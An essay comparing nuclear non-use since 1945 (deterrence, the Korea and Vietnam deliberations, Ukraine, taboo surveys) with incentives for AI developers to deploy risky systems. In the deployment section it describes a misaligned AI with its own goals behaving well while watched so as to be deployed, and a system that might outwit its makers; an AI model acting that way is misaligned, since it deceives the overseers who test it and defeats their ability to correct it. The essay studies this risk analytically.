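# Why nuclear weapons went unused and whether AI developers face the same restraint

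## The claim and the terms it uses

In August 1945 the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. No state has detonated a nuclear weapon in war since, although nine states now have them and several of those have fought long wars. Scholars disagree about why. Their explanations include fear of retaliation, the weapons' limited military value, concern for reputation, and a moral prohibition that developed after 1945.

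The question matters to people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) because many of them compare AI to nuclear weapons. In 2023 the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. Non-use can seem like good news because it suggests that people can keep a catastrophic technology in check for a long time. OODA Loop's *American tech companies need to help build AI weaponry*, an excerpt from an opinion piece, describes humanity's management of the bomb as "remarkable", though "dozens of times nearly catastrophic". Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, also treat non-use as a success, but they think AI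 policy can hope for only a fraction of that success.

A gloomier argument starts from what the people in charge stand to gain and lose:

1. A state that used nuclear weapons would have faced retaliation, and would have gained little.
2. A company or state that deploys a capable AI system gains profit, or an advantage over its rivals.
3. If the system proves dangerous, its developer bears only part of the harm.
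4. So the long absence of nuclear use is weak evidence that dangerous AI systems will stay undeployed.

A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, makes a stronger version of the claim about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can do. It argues that Washington and Beijing both race because everyone shares the risk of extinction while only the winner gets the prize. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models the same argument formally. In the model, a nuclear power can safely wait because it can retaliate, but an AI developer gets no protection from waiting.

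The conclusion in step 4 is narrower than either of these. It concerns what one can infer from the nuclear record, so someone could accept it and still expect developers to be careful, for instance because courts or regulators force them to be. The usual complaint about nuclear analogies is that AI is a general-purpose technology, mostly in private hands and hard to detect. That complaint doesn't defeat the conclusion, because the argument relies on a difference between the two cases. Hatz makes the general point that it is useful to learn why something that worked for nuclear weapons would fail for AI.

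Premises 1 and 3 are weaker than they look. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Korea or Vietnam, where its enemies had none, so premise 1 cannot rest entirely on fear of nuclear retaliation. In the worst AI scenarios, the developer's executives die along with everyone else, which is hard to reconcile with premise 3.

### Why small yearly chances matter

Suppose that an event has the same chance, *h*, of happening in any given year, and that each year is independent of the others. The chance of *n* quiet years in a row is (1 − *h*)^*n*. The chance that the event happens at least once in that time, its cumulative hazard, is

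1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*.

For 80 years, roughly the span since 1945, the formula gives these figures:

| Chance per year (*h*) | Chance of 80 quiet years | Chance of at least one event |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 8% |
| 1% | 45% | 55% |
| 3% | 9% | 91% |
| 5% | 1.7% | 98.3% |

Eighty years without nuclear use are strong evidence against a 5% yearly chance of use, because such a streak is about 27 times more likely at 1%. The streak is only about twice as likely at 0.1% as at 1%, so it gives little reason to prefer one of those rates over the other. Yet they lead to very different forecasts. At 1% a year, nuclear use is more likely than not within the next 80 years, while at 0.1% it probably would not happen for several centuries.

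The real yearly chance surely varied. It must have been higher in October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union confronted each other over missiles in Cuba, than in most other months of the Cold War. The calculation can allow for this by multiplying together each year's chance of passing without nuclear use. Either way, a restraint that usually works is not enough, because it has to hold in every crisis and under every leader.

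Optimists and pessimists can both use the formula, but they disagree about whether decision-makers have reasons that keep *h* very low, year after year. Premise 1 is that the leaders of nuclear states had such reasons, and premises 2 and 3 are that AI developers mostly lack them.

AI also involves more decision-makers. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the funder Open Philanthropy, observes that any single decision to deploy may add little risk, but small risks accumulate over time and across many developers. With *m* developers, the exponent in the formula becomes *m* × *n*. If twenty developers each have a 1% chance a year of a disastrous deployment, the chance of at least one disaster over ten years is 87%. If each developer's yearly chance is 0.1%, the figure falls to 18%. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable machine-learning models built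 by firms in 2023 and two built by governments, which suggests that most of these decisions are made outside any government's chain of command.

The 87% figure assumes that developers fail independently, which they probably would not. Carlsmith notes that safety can be correlated across developers. If one finds it easy to achieve alignment (getting a system to pursue the ends its developers intend), others probably will too. This correlation lowers the chance of at least one disaster but makes several at once more likely.

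### Deterrence, self-deterrence and missing gains

Premise 1 lumps together several reasons for restraint, and strategists have separate names for some of them.

Deterrence is restraint that an adversary produces by threatening harm. *Rethinking the Relevance of Self-Deterrence* (Michaels 2024) cites a common definition by the political scientists Alexander George and Richard Smoke, in which one side persuades the other that the costs or risks of an action outweigh its benefits. Between nuclear powers, the threat depends on the ability to launch a second strike, a retaliatory nuclear attack by a state that has already been hit. If a first strike could destroy all of the victim's nuclear weapons, the attacker would have no nuclear retaliation to fear.

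*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, lists what this kind of deterrence requires. A state must see the attack coming and know who launched it. Enough of its weapons must survive for it to retaliate, and the retaliation must get through. There must be a clear line that triggers retaliation, in this case the launch itself, and the would-be attacker must understand all of this in advance. Where these conditions hold, using nuclear weapons "may simply be irrational", according to *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a paper on automated nuclear systems.

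"Self-deterrence" has a messier history. Michaels dates the first references to the late 1970s and early 1980s, when the word meant little more than self-restraint and usually expressed a worry that the United States or NATO would be unwilling to use nuclear weapons. Some writers applied it to the fear of Soviet retaliation for a strike on the Soviet Union, which Michaels regards as a misuse because "deterrence" already covers it. The word better fitted NATO's reluctance to use nuclear weapons on West German territory to stop an invasion, because the feared damage would have come from NATO's own weapons.

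The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the term its first serious scholarly treatment in the early 1980s. He used it to describe misperception, where leaders hold back because of "figments of their imagination". His example was Britain in the 1930s, which feared much more from the German air force than it could do or intended to do. Michaels thinks this left the boundary with ordinary deterrence unclear, because the German air force did exist.

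Richard Ned Lebow soon widened the idea to include the domestic political, moral and psychological consequences that leaders expect from a policy. He suspected that these restrain leaders at least as much as the fear of punishment from abroad. By 2016, T. V. Paul had tied the term to reputation, in particular to worries about reputation that arise from moral, legal and other norms. Michaels finds that too narrow. He says self-deterrence succeeds when a potential attacker holds back for fear of consequences *other than those the adversary has threatened*.

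During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy feared that the Soviets would seize West Berlin if he attacked Cuba. The Soviet government had issued a vague nuclear warning but had not mentioned Berlin, so by that test Michaels counts Kennedy's fear as self-deterrence, even though he feared a form of retaliation. Strict usage excludes the fear of retaliation that an adversary has actually threatened, which during the Cold War meant above all a nuclear reply to a nuclear attack.

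Premise 1 includes fear of retaliation, so "self-deterrence" is the wrong name for what it describes. A better name is "self-restraining incentives". This term covers any drawback or lack of benefit, including the risk of retaliation, that makes an actor prefer not to act out of self-interest.

Missing gains belong on the list because actors may forgo an action that offers them nothing, even if they don't fear its consequences. Michaels asks why Germany did not use poison gas against Poland in 1939, or against Belgium, the Netherlands and Norway in 1940, when those countries had almost no prospect of replying with gas. Gas may have offered no military advantage, Hitler and his generals may have had bad memories of it from the First World War, or they may have feared alienating international opinion and provoking others to use gas. Michaels finds the last explanation at least as plausible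 as the others. Germany also faced deterrence from May 1942, when Churchill made the first explicit Allied threat, promising to answer gas attacks on the Soviet Union with gas attacks on Germany.

Motives are also hard to tell apart in the case of nuclear weapons. Nina Tannenwald attributes non-use to a nuclear taboo, a moral prohibition backed by the expectation that whoever breaks it will suffer terrible consequences. Paul instead describes a "tradition of non-use", a weaker restraint based on reputation and precedent. *Out of the Loop Again* lists what a state might suffer for using nuclear weapons, even against an enemy that has none: economic sanctions, lost standing, conventional military retaliation, and long efforts by other states to balance against it.

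The mix of motives matters because not all of them apply equally to AI. No adversary keeps a second strike in reserve against a company that releases a new model. If threats of retaliation were the main reason nuclear weapons went unused after 1945, AI developers lack the main restraint on nuclear states. Reputation and moral revulsion could in principle restrain developers too, if society came to condemn reckless AI deployment. To the extent that these motives kept nuclear weapons unused, premise 1 is wrong about the nuclear case, and the gap between the two technologies is smaller than the argument implies.

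### How a developer decides whether to deploy

Carlsmith defines deployment as the point when a system leaves development and testing and enters a position of real-world influence, even if it exerts that influence through people who follow its instructions. The definition covers use inside a company as well as release to the public. For simplicity, he treats deployment as a single moment, but he acknowledges that in practice people often hand over influence gradually.

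He then asks why anybody would deploy a misaligned AI system, one that pursues ends its developers did not intend. He is concerned specifically with misaligned systems that seek power over people. He answers by separating what decision-makers believe about the system from what they stand to gain or lose.

AI developers' beliefs about how a system might fail depend on how hard they have looked for failures, how good their tools are, whether test conditions resemble real use, past experience with such failures, and whether the system is deceiving its testers.

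Carlsmith's list of incentives to release an AI system includes profit, power, prestige, the chance to cure diseases or solve other social problems, and the momentum of scientific discovery. Competition adds the desire to keep up with a rival or to stop someone else from deploying first. Developers can get some of these benefits even if the system is misaligned, because it may earn money for years before anything goes wrong. The incentives against release include poor sales if the product is unreliable, legal and regulatory penalties, damage to reputation, fear for oneself and one's family, and concern for other people.

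A simple inequality shows how the parts combine. Let *q* be the developer's estimate of the chance that the system is misaligned. Let *G* be the gain if it is aligned, *g* the gain it brings even if it is misaligned, and *c* the part of the damage that the developer counts as its own loss. If the alternative is to scrap the project and get nothing, deployment looks worthwhile when

(1 − *q*)*G* + *q*(*g* − *c*) > 0.

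If *G* = 10, *g* = 4 and *c* = 100, in any unit, a developer who knew that the system was misaligned would expect to lose 96 and would not go ahead. A developer who put the chance of misalignment at 5% would expect to gain 4.7 and would go ahead. The break-even point is a little over 9%. Real decision-makers may never write down such a calculation, as Carlsmith says of his own scheme, and they usually have other options, such as more testing or retraining. Still, the example shows how a developer with every reason to avoid disaster can choose to risk one. Premise 3 bears on *c*, which may be far smaller than the damage to everyone.

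This is why a system that looks useful is the dangerous case. People tend not to buy or use products that obviously fail. Carlsmith remarks that people would not fly if engineers could not build planes that stay in the air, and that a house-cleaning robot that killed cats would not sell. Firms also lose money on mistakes they fail to catch. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost the company an estimated $20 billion directly, and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. A system that does excellent work in every test gets past all these checks. Its good results lower *q* and raise *G*, whether or not it will behave as well in situations that nobody tested.

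Deception would make this worse, because a system that has its own goals and understands that deployment would help it reach them has a reason to behave well while people are watching. Carlsmith adds that even developers who suspect a problem may find the benefits too attractive to refuse. He imagines scientists who breed chimpanzees smarter than humans, confine them to a laboratory, and find that the chimpanzees can design vaccines and win elections for whoever employs them. In a pandemic, the pressure to use the chimpanzees would be intense, and those who refused would fall behind rivals who used them.

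Carlsmith does not think any of this makes reckless deployment inevitable. He notes that drug companies compete fiercely to be first without an obvious race to the bottom on safety, possibly because market forces, regulation and liability have set a minimum standard. Whether AI will have a comparable standard is an empirical question, and the stronger that standard is, the weaker premises 2 and 3 are.

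The framework also shows that the four-step argument leaves out a difference in what leaders and developers know. A leader who orders a nuclear strike knows that it will kill enormous numbers of people, and is uncertain mainly about what happens afterwards. An AI developer may be unsure whether the product is dangerous at all. Because leaders could foresee the harm they declined to cause, eight decades of nuclear restraint cannot show whether developers will recognise a harm that is not apparent from good test results, even if the two groups faced identical incentives.

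### Fielding a weapon and detonating one

Nuclear weapons have gone unused since 1945 only in the sense that no government has detonated one in war. Governments have built tens of thousands of them, fitted them to bombers, missiles and submarines, kept many ready to launch, and used them to threaten one another. Any lesson for AI developers depends on whether deploying an AI system is more like fielding a nuclear weapon or detonating one.

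The motives for releasing an AI model are more like those for fielding nuclear weapons than those for using them. A state that fields nuclear weapons gets protection and standing without detonating any, much as a company earns revenue from an AI model without any disaster taking place. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* states that companies have an incentive to make their models widely available because that is how they become profitable.

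If fielding is the right parallel, the nuclear record gives no reason to expect restraint from AI developers. States that built nuclear weapons fielded them in huge numbers despite the danger. Many other states never built any, and Klyman and Piliero credit the world with limiting the spread of the weapons as well as their use. But they attribute this partly to a sharp line between civil and military nuclear programmes and partly to equipment that is hard to move unnoticed, and they find neither in AI. On this reading, step 4 is too mild, because nuclear history is positive evidence that governments accept a dangerous technology when they benefit from possessing it. Premise 1, which is about the consequences of detonation, then has no role in the argument.

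The world has survived the fielding of nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney point out that warheads are inert and very difficult to launch without human prompting, so a state can keep them for decades in the hope of never using them. An advanced AI system, by contrast, may act by itself. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point draws the same contrast between nuclear security, which comes down to controlling people through chains of command, locks and treaties, and AI safety, which also means controlling a system that might outwit its makers.

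When the concern is harm, deploying an AI system is best compared to detonating a nuclear weapon, because a catastrophic deployment, like a nuclear strike, would be the act that caused the deaths. With this parallel, the argument works as its proponents intend. They argue that leaders had reasons not to detonate, that developers have fewer reasons not to deploy, and that restraint in one case tells us little about the other.

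The weakness of this reading is that hardly any deployment looks like a detonation beforehand. The Modern War Institute article contrasts the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whose effects were instant and visible to all, with the arrival of superintelligent AI, which people might recognise only slowly. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, likewise calls it misleadingly simple to equate AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack. Nuclear deterrence relies on that suddenness. Wildeford and Delaney write that the major nuclear powers tolerate one another's arsenals and treat a launch as the line nobody may cross. They find no equally clear line in the gradual development of AI.

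Deploying an AI system resembles fielding a nuclear weapon in its motives, but if the system is badly misaligned, the consequences may resemble those of detonating one, so neither comparison is enough by itself. A country benefits from fielding nuclear weapons, and its leaders must make a second decision, to use them, before the harm occurs. Leaders have declined to do so for 81 years. A misaligned AI system may cause harm without any second human decision. The developer's incentives can affect whether it deploys the system and how thoroughly it checks the system first. After that, much depends on what the system does and whether people can stop it.

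This changes what determines *h*. For nuclear use, *h* is the chance that some leader gives the order, plus a smaller chance of accident. For AI, it is roughly *r* × *q* × *s*, where *r* is the number of consequential deployments in a year, *q* is now the actual chance that any one of them is dangerously misaligned, and *s* is the chance that people fail to correct the problem in time. Ten such deployments a year, with *q* at 1% and *s* at 10%, give a yearly hazard of about 1%. At that rate, 80 years without such a failure are slightly less likely than not. Profit and competition raise *r*, and they also raise *q* when they reduce the time for testing. The nuclear record is relevant to *r* at most, because it suggests that states deploy dangerous technology when they benefit from doing so. It doesn't help estimate *q* or *s*, because a warhead has no goals of its own.

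## Korea, Vietnam and Ukraine: nuclear non-use without assured retaliation in kind

Premise 1 is weakest where a nuclear state fought an enemy that had no nuclear weapons, as the United States did in Korea and Vietnam and Russia has done in Ukraine since 2022. Tens of thousands of American and Russian soldiers died in these wars, yet neither country detonated a nuclear weapon.

These wars are imperfect tests. The Soviet Union backed North Korea and North Vietnam, and the United States, Britain and France have backed Ukraine, so nuclear retaliation was conceivable in each war, though far from assured.

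### Korea, 1950–53

When the Korean War began in June 1950, the United States had nearly 300 atomic bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could carry them to Soviet targets. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb ten months earlier. It could have struck American cities only by sending bombers on one-way flights or by smuggling weapons into harbours on merchant ships. Japanese cities and American troops in Korea were easier to reach.

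In late November, after Chinese armies had entered the war, a reporter asked President Truman whether the steps he was prepared to take included the atomic bomb. Truman answered that they included every weapon the United States had. The White House then clarified that only the president could authorise the bomb's use and that he had not done so (quoted in The President and the Bomb's *1952 FRUS Staff Study*, 1952).

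Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, hurried to Washington. On 7 December Truman told him that he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain, according to the *Memorandum for the Record* (1950) by Jessup, the American ambassador at large. Attlee asked whether to put this in writing. Truman refused, saying that writing down a man's word did not make it any better. American officials, who had wanted no commitment that restricted the United States, then asked the British to delete the promise from their minutes. The British cut it from the copy they gave Washington but kept it in their own files.

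Jones (2011), in *Great Britain, the United States, and Consultation*, describes the same quarrel continuing until 1954, with the British pressing for a formal agreement and the Americans determined to decide alone. Allies could make it politically harder for the United States to use the bomb, but they could not veto its use.

They also objected on military grounds. A Canadian memorandum of 3 December, summarised in Canada Declassified's *Korea and the Atomic Bomb* (1950), warned against wasting the "ultimate strategic weapon" in an area of secondary importance. The American stockpile was limited, and its main purpose was to deter or fight the Soviet Union. PBS notes that if the United States had used the bomb and Chinese troops had kept advancing, the bomb would have looked ineffective and lost some of its power to deter elsewhere.

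Using atomic weapons in Korea does not seem to have risked much revulsion at home. According to Small Wars Journal's *Nuclear Weapons and the Korean War*, a majority of Americans supported atomic use there in November 1951. Truman did not permanently rule it out either. According to a passage quoted by Forces News, in January 1952 he favoured an ultimatum to Moscow, with the destruction of Soviet and Chinese cities to follow if the war widened. Three months later the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, recommended using atomic weapons tactically, against military targets in the field.

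President Eisenhower, who took office in January 1953, was more openly interested in using atomic weapons. On 11 February he suggested a tactical atomic strike on Kaesong, an area of about 28 square miles that both sides had spared because of the armistice talks. The American commander believed it was now full of enemy troops. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 131st Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953) also records Secretary of State John Foster Dulles saying that the United States should try to break down the "false distinction" between atomic and other weapons. Eisenhower said that if the allies objected, Washington might ask them to supply three or more extra divisions instead.

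Some of his generals doubted that the bomb would help much. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of the Substance of Discussion* records the reasons that General Collins, the army's chief of staff, gave State Department officials at a meeting that spring. The enemy had dug in along 150 miles of front, and recent tests had shown that well-entrenched men could survive very close to an explosion. Troops in the open were little easier to hit. American reconnaissance found concentrations as large as a division, but most would have moved before a bomb could arrive.

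The American side offered far better targets. Collins pointed to the ports of Pusan and Inchon, and to any fleet that tried to land troops. Planners had worried about this for some time. The Nautilus Institute's *Tactical Employment of Atomic Weapons* describes a March 1951 study of Pusan's vulnerability, done when 80% of supplies came through the port.

At the same meeting, Paul Nitze of the State Department said there was no "unshakeable policy barrier" to atomic use. He thought the decision should depend on whether the advantages outweighed the disadvantages. The disadvantages he saw were trouble with allies, a loss of respect for the stockpile if the weapons proved less effective than expected, and possible Soviet retaliation in kind.

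Eisenhower reasoned in much the same way. At a special meeting on 31 March, he admitted that Korea had few good tactical targets, but thought atomic weapons would be worth using if they brought a substantial victory and an advance to the narrow "waist" of the peninsula. When a civilian adviser urged him to use a couple of bombs, he replied that the allies feared becoming the battleground in an atomic war. According to the Office of the Historian's record of the meeting (1953), he and Dulles agreed that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would have to go, though Dulles conceded that world opinion ruled out using an atomic bomb for the time being.

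By May the discussion had moved beyond Korea's borders, where the military case was much stronger. On 6 May Eisenhower proposed testing a bomb on North Korean airfields and said he had come to see it as "simply another weapon in our arsenal", according to the Office of the Historian's memorandum of the council's 143rd meeting (1953). General Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, doubted the airfields were suitable.

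A week later the generals told the council that no operation outside Korea could really succeed without atomic weapons. They wanted to use them in considerable numbers, which they thought would be highly advantageous from a strictly military point of view. The acting secretary of state, Walter Bedell Smith, then described the political risks. He said that allies might withdraw their troops from Korea, that NATO would probably fall apart for a time, and that the council had to expect Soviet intervention and perhaps a general war. He also thought a quick victory would bring many of the allies back. Eisenhower answered that many Europeans would rather surrender to communism than endure a global war, and that the United States could not do without them, according to the Office of the Historian's memorandum of this 144th meeting (1953). At another meeting he said his "one great anxiety" about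 expanding the war was Soviet air attacks on Japan's almost defenceless cities, as the Office of the Historian records.

The reasons for restraint depended on the target. The bomb was expected to achieve little inside Korea but a good deal in Manchuria, the part of China where the enemy had its air bases. There, fear of a wider war and of losing allies mattered more. Nobody knows whether those fears would have lasted, because the two sides signed an armistice in July 1953. According to the Office of the Historian, the Joint Chiefs afterwards planned to answer any renewed Chinese attack with a massive atomic air strike.

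### Vietnam and the JASON study

In the spring of 1966 the physicist Freeman Dyson heard a senior Pentagon official suggest that the United States could "toss in a nuke" now and then so that its enemy would never know what to expect. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A Bad Idea in Vietnam, an Even Worse Idea Today*, the remark so appalled Dyson and three colleagues that they decided to examine the idea systematically. All four belonged to JASON, a group of scientists who advised the Pentagon during the summer. Their then-secret report, *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* by Dyson, Gomer and colleagues (1967), is the most detailed public analysis of what nuclear weapons could have done in Vietnam.

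The authors limited the question so that they could treat it as a technical one. They assumed that the United States would hit only military targets in the war zone and would avoid civilian casualties where practicable. They then reviewed the possible targets, compared nuclear with conventional weapons, and examined war games that RAND and the Research Analysis Corporation had already run. In a separate part, they considered what would happen if the enemy acquired nuclear weapons from the Soviet Union or China.

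Bridges, airfields and missile sites were good targets, but troops were poor ones because American forces could rarely find them. More explosive power would not have solved this problem. In one exercise, a reconnaissance aircraft flew eight sorties over a set of military targets and detected none. A slower aircraft detected 31% of 72 items in three sorties.

The war games had made nuclear weapons look more effective than that. In one RAND game, 34 weapons killed 33,000 invaders, or nearly 1,000 each. In two games at the Research Analysis Corporation, the average was about 100 casualties per strike. Dyson and colleagues trusted the lower figure more, mainly because the players in those two games had let the enemy adapt to nuclear attack. RAND's players had sent 310,000 men through mountain passes within a few days, whereas the North Vietnamese army moved in small groups over months. Even 100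 casualties per strike seemed unlikely in Vietnam. All the games were also too short, covering days or weeks of a war that would last years. They guessed that each game would have ended in stalemate if played for longer, with the enemy back in the forest.

Large nuclear weapons could block supply trails by blowing down forests, but only temporarily. Several hundred 100-kiloton bombs might close the trails only for the month or two that 50,000 men would need to clear a substantial part of them. (A kiloton is the explosive energy of 1,000 tons of TNT.) Because "a tree can only be blown down once", further strikes would achieve much less.

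The other idea was a belt of radioactive fallout. Suppose that bombs spread *Y* megatons of fission products evenly along a front *L* miles wide. Someone who walks across at three miles an hour two weeks later receives a dose of roughly

800 × *Y*/*L* rem,

where a rem is a unit of radiation dose. The depth of the belt drops out, because a deeper belt means a longer walk through thinner fallout. The authors took 40 rem as a dose that soldiers would accept, since a man could cross twice without noticeable effects. Even a belt that weak needs one megaton for every 20 miles, renewed every two weeks, which comes to 130 megatons a year for a 100-mile front. People living 200 miles downwind would receive about 30 rem every two weeks while the wind blew their way. If it did so half the time, they would receive about 400 rem in a year. Any belt that stopped soldiers would therefore threaten the lives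 of civilians far away.

That left the steady bombing of supply lines, which the air force was already doing with conventional weapons in a campaign called Rolling Thunder. Its aircraft had flown more than 28,000 attack sorties in a year. A RAND study estimated that one tactical nuclear weapon could replace about 12 of these sorties, so replacing them all would have taken about 2,400 weapons. The authors raised the figure to about 3,000 a year because the bombing had paused for 37 days that year. They called this an extravagant use of the stockpile while other countries kept theirs intact. The Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in the South, could still have carried supplies on foot and by bicycle.

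The report's greater concern was that the enemy could use the same weapons. American forces in Vietnam occupied 14 main bases, which contained about 70 crowded target areas. About 100 ten-kiloton weapons, delivered together from just outside the perimeters, would have essentially destroyed the American ability to fight. The Soviet Union could easily have spared that many. The report estimates that guerrillas could mount a light attack within weeks of American first use and a heavy one within three to six months. Moscow might have felt compelled to help, either to protect its standing among communist countries or to keep its own threats credible. The report also allows that fear of general war might have kept Moscow from responding at all.

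They concluded that use by one side would bring no decisive advantage and that use by both sides would be a disaster for the United States. They judged the political effects of first use "uniformly bad" and possibly catastrophic, since it would weaken the barrier against nuclear weapons everywhere and might lead Japan to renounce its treaty obligations.

The study has weaknesses as evidence. It took only three man-months, it describes most of its conclusions as tentative, and the people who wrote it began with a strong dislike of using nuclear weapons. Readers can still check its arithmetic, whatever the writers' bias. But the study doesn't explain why President Johnson held back. According to 19FortyFive, officers made secret nuclear plans for the besieged base of Khe Sanh in 1968, and Johnson cancelled the work when he discovered it. This suggests that a lack of good targets was not what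 held him back.

### Ukraine since 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and soon put its nuclear forces on alert. Weiner notes in *The Ethics of Choosing Deterrence* that people took the alert as a threat against outside interference. Some count the threat as a success because NATO countries sent no troops, but Weiner counts it as a failure because they sent increasingly sophisticated weapons. President Putin has continued to issue warnings. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin, 2025) quotes one that Russia would use nuclear weapons to protect the state's existence, sovereignty and independence.

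The danger seems to have been greatest in autumn 2022, when Ukrainian forces were recapturing territory and Putin said his threats were not a bluff. The journalist Bob Woodward later reported an American intelligence estimate of a 50% chance of nuclear use if Ukraine trapped the Russian troops around Kherson. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, later said the probability had perhaps risen from 5% to 15%. The two figures are hard to compare because the 50% estimate applied only if the troops were trapped. Russia withdrew from Kherson city in November, and its troops were never trapped.

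The American government warned Moscow privately and did not publish the details. Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, said in 2024 that Washington had threatened to strike Russian targets in Ukraine with conventional weapons if Russia set off a nuclear weapon, even if the explosion killed nobody. The retired American general David Petraeus had predicted a similar response in October 2022, including the sinking of Russia's Black Sea fleet. If Sikorski's account is right, the warning was deterrence in the strict sense, although the threatened response was not nuclear.

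Russia also risked offending countries it could not easily replace as customers and diplomatic partners. India's defence minister told his Russian counterpart in October 2022 that neither side should resort to nuclear weapons. The following month China's leader, Xi Jinping, publicly opposed using or threatening to use them. Blinken later said he had reason to believe China had also raised the matter with Moscow directly.

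A nuclear strike on Ukraine would probably have brought Russia only a modest military gain. Ukrainian units were spread along a very long front, so a single weapon would have destroyed few of them, much as in Korea and Vietnam. Fallout could have drifted over Russian troops or over land that Russia claimed. In October 2022 Putin said that a nuclear strike on Ukraine would make no political or military sense. He had an interest in sounding calm, so his statement is weaker evidence than the private minutes from 1953.

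In November 2024 Russia broadened its published doctrine to allow nuclear use in response to an attack by a non-nuclear state backed by a nuclear power. As of December 2026 it had not used a nuclear weapon. Without Russian records, nobody outside the Kremlin can say how much each of these pressures mattered.

### Prudence, taboo, tradition, convention and luck

Goddard and Larkin write that scholars usually divide explanations for nuclear non-use into "rationalist" ones, in which leaders weigh consequences, and "normative" ones, in which they follow a sense of what is acceptable.

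Fear of retaliation is the best-known rationalist explanation, and it fits direct confrontations between nuclear powers best. *Rethinking the Bomb* calls it a powerful account of why the great powers have not fought one another, but notes that American governments kept spending heavily on nuclear superiority, which makes little sense if they thought fear of retaliation was enough to prevent war. In the three wars above, the possible retaliation took only weaker forms: Soviet bombers over Japan, smuggled weapons at American bases, or a conventional strike on Russian forces.

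Vietnam is the best case for the explanation that nuclear weapons went unused because they had little military value. The JASON study found that one-sided use would achieve little, even before considering any enemy response. Korea supports the same explanation for the fighting on the peninsula. The explanation is plausible for Ukraine, but the evidence is thin.

Nina Tannenwald traces the nuclear taboo to revulsion at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. She argues that leaders either came to believe in the taboo or expected their publics to enforce it, and that Eisenhower held back in Korea largely because of how people at home and abroad would react. The minutes support part of this. Dulles did think world opinion stood in the way of using nuclear weapons, but he and Eisenhower regarded the taboo as an obstacle to remove, and the allies mainly feared becoming a battlefield. Still, a leader who feels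 no revulsion may have to reckon with people who do. Their moral beliefs then give the leader a practical reason for restraint, which makes it hard to distinguish taboo from prudence.

T. V. Paul's weaker tradition of non-use, based on reputation and precedent, fits the war in Ukraine, where India and China could object to nuclear use without taking Ukraine's side. It fits Korea in 1950 poorly because nuclear weapons had then gone unused for only five years, which set little precedent.

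Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, described non-use as a convention that people respect because they expect others to respect it. The line between nuclear and conventional weapons is useful because it is clear, even though some nuclear weapons are smaller than the largest conventional bombs. Once a state has used one small nuclear weapon, it is hard to find another obvious place to stop. Schelling did not recall the American government caring much about protecting such a convention during the Korean War. By 1964, President Johnson was speaking of "19 peril-filled years" without nuclear use and treating any decision to use nuclear weapons as political rather than military. Between Korea and Vietnam, the convention may have grown out of restraint that began for other reasons.

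Luck is a rival to all of these explanations. Weiner, following the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas, argues that people have credited deterrence with outcomes that owed much to chance. In 1983, for example, a Soviet warning system falsely reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, did not report an attack, though another officer probably would have. Chance also spared leaders some of their hardest decisions. The landing at Inchon in September 1950 rescued the American position before anyone had to decide whether to save it with atomic bombs, and the Korean armistice and the Russian retreat from Kherson similarly eased the pressure to make such a choice. Some of the years without nuclear use are therefore weaker evidence of restraint, because leaders never reached the point where they had to choose.

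### What surveys find about the taboo

In a July 2015 experiment, published in 2017, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested the strength of the taboo among ordinary Americans by asking them about a war that might tempt them to break it. According to Stanford News (2017), a representative sample of the American public read an invented news story in which Iran attacks a US warship, Congress declares war, and the president must choose between a march on Tehran and a nuclear strike on an Iranian city. The choice imitated the one the United States faced over Japan in 1945.

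The ground invasion was expected to kill 20,000 American soldiers. The researchers told some respondents that the nuclear strike would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians and told others that it would kill two million. Another version replaced the nuclear strike with a conventional bombing that would also kill 100,000, so the researchers could separate dislike of nuclear weapons from dislike of killing civilians.

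About 60% of respondents approved of the nuclear strike that killed 100,000, and almost as many approved of the one that killed two million, Sagan told an audience, according to The Harvard Crimson (2017). The difference was not statistically significant. Approval meant supporting the president's decision after the fact, which is easier than choosing the strike oneself. When asked what they would prefer, almost half still chose to kill two million civilians, according to Washington Monthly. War on the Rocks reports that this strike was the only one of the three air strikes that respondents liked less than the invasion. Sagan and Valentino's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* concludes that Americans have not developed the taboo that many scholars attribute to them. The two also doubt that public opinion would seriously constrain a president in wartime, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's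 *U.S. public opinion on nuclear war*.

Goddard and Larkin review the replies. In 2013 Sagan, Valentino and Daryl Press had run a similar experiment about an attack on al-Qaeda and found little sign of moral constraint. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reran Sagan and Valentino's Iran experiment with different wording and questions about the laws of war, and found that norms against targeting civilians significantly reduced support. Other researchers found less support when they told people about the disadvantages of nuclear use. Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco found that Russians rejected even a demonstration explosion in an unpopulated area. Such an explosion would kill almost nobody, so this result suggests an aversion to the weapon itself.

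The results are more consistent than they first appear. Sagan, Valentino and Janina Dill later found that American, British, French and Israeli respondents all preferred conventional weapons when other things were equal, but accepted nuclear weapons when those were more effective. In the Iran scenario, using the bomb offered a way to avoid 20,000 American deaths. In Korea and Vietnam, the people who knew most about the weapons doubted that they would be so useful. The Iran survey is therefore good evidence that a taboo would not hold the public back when the gain is large, but poor evidence about why leaders held back when the gain was small.

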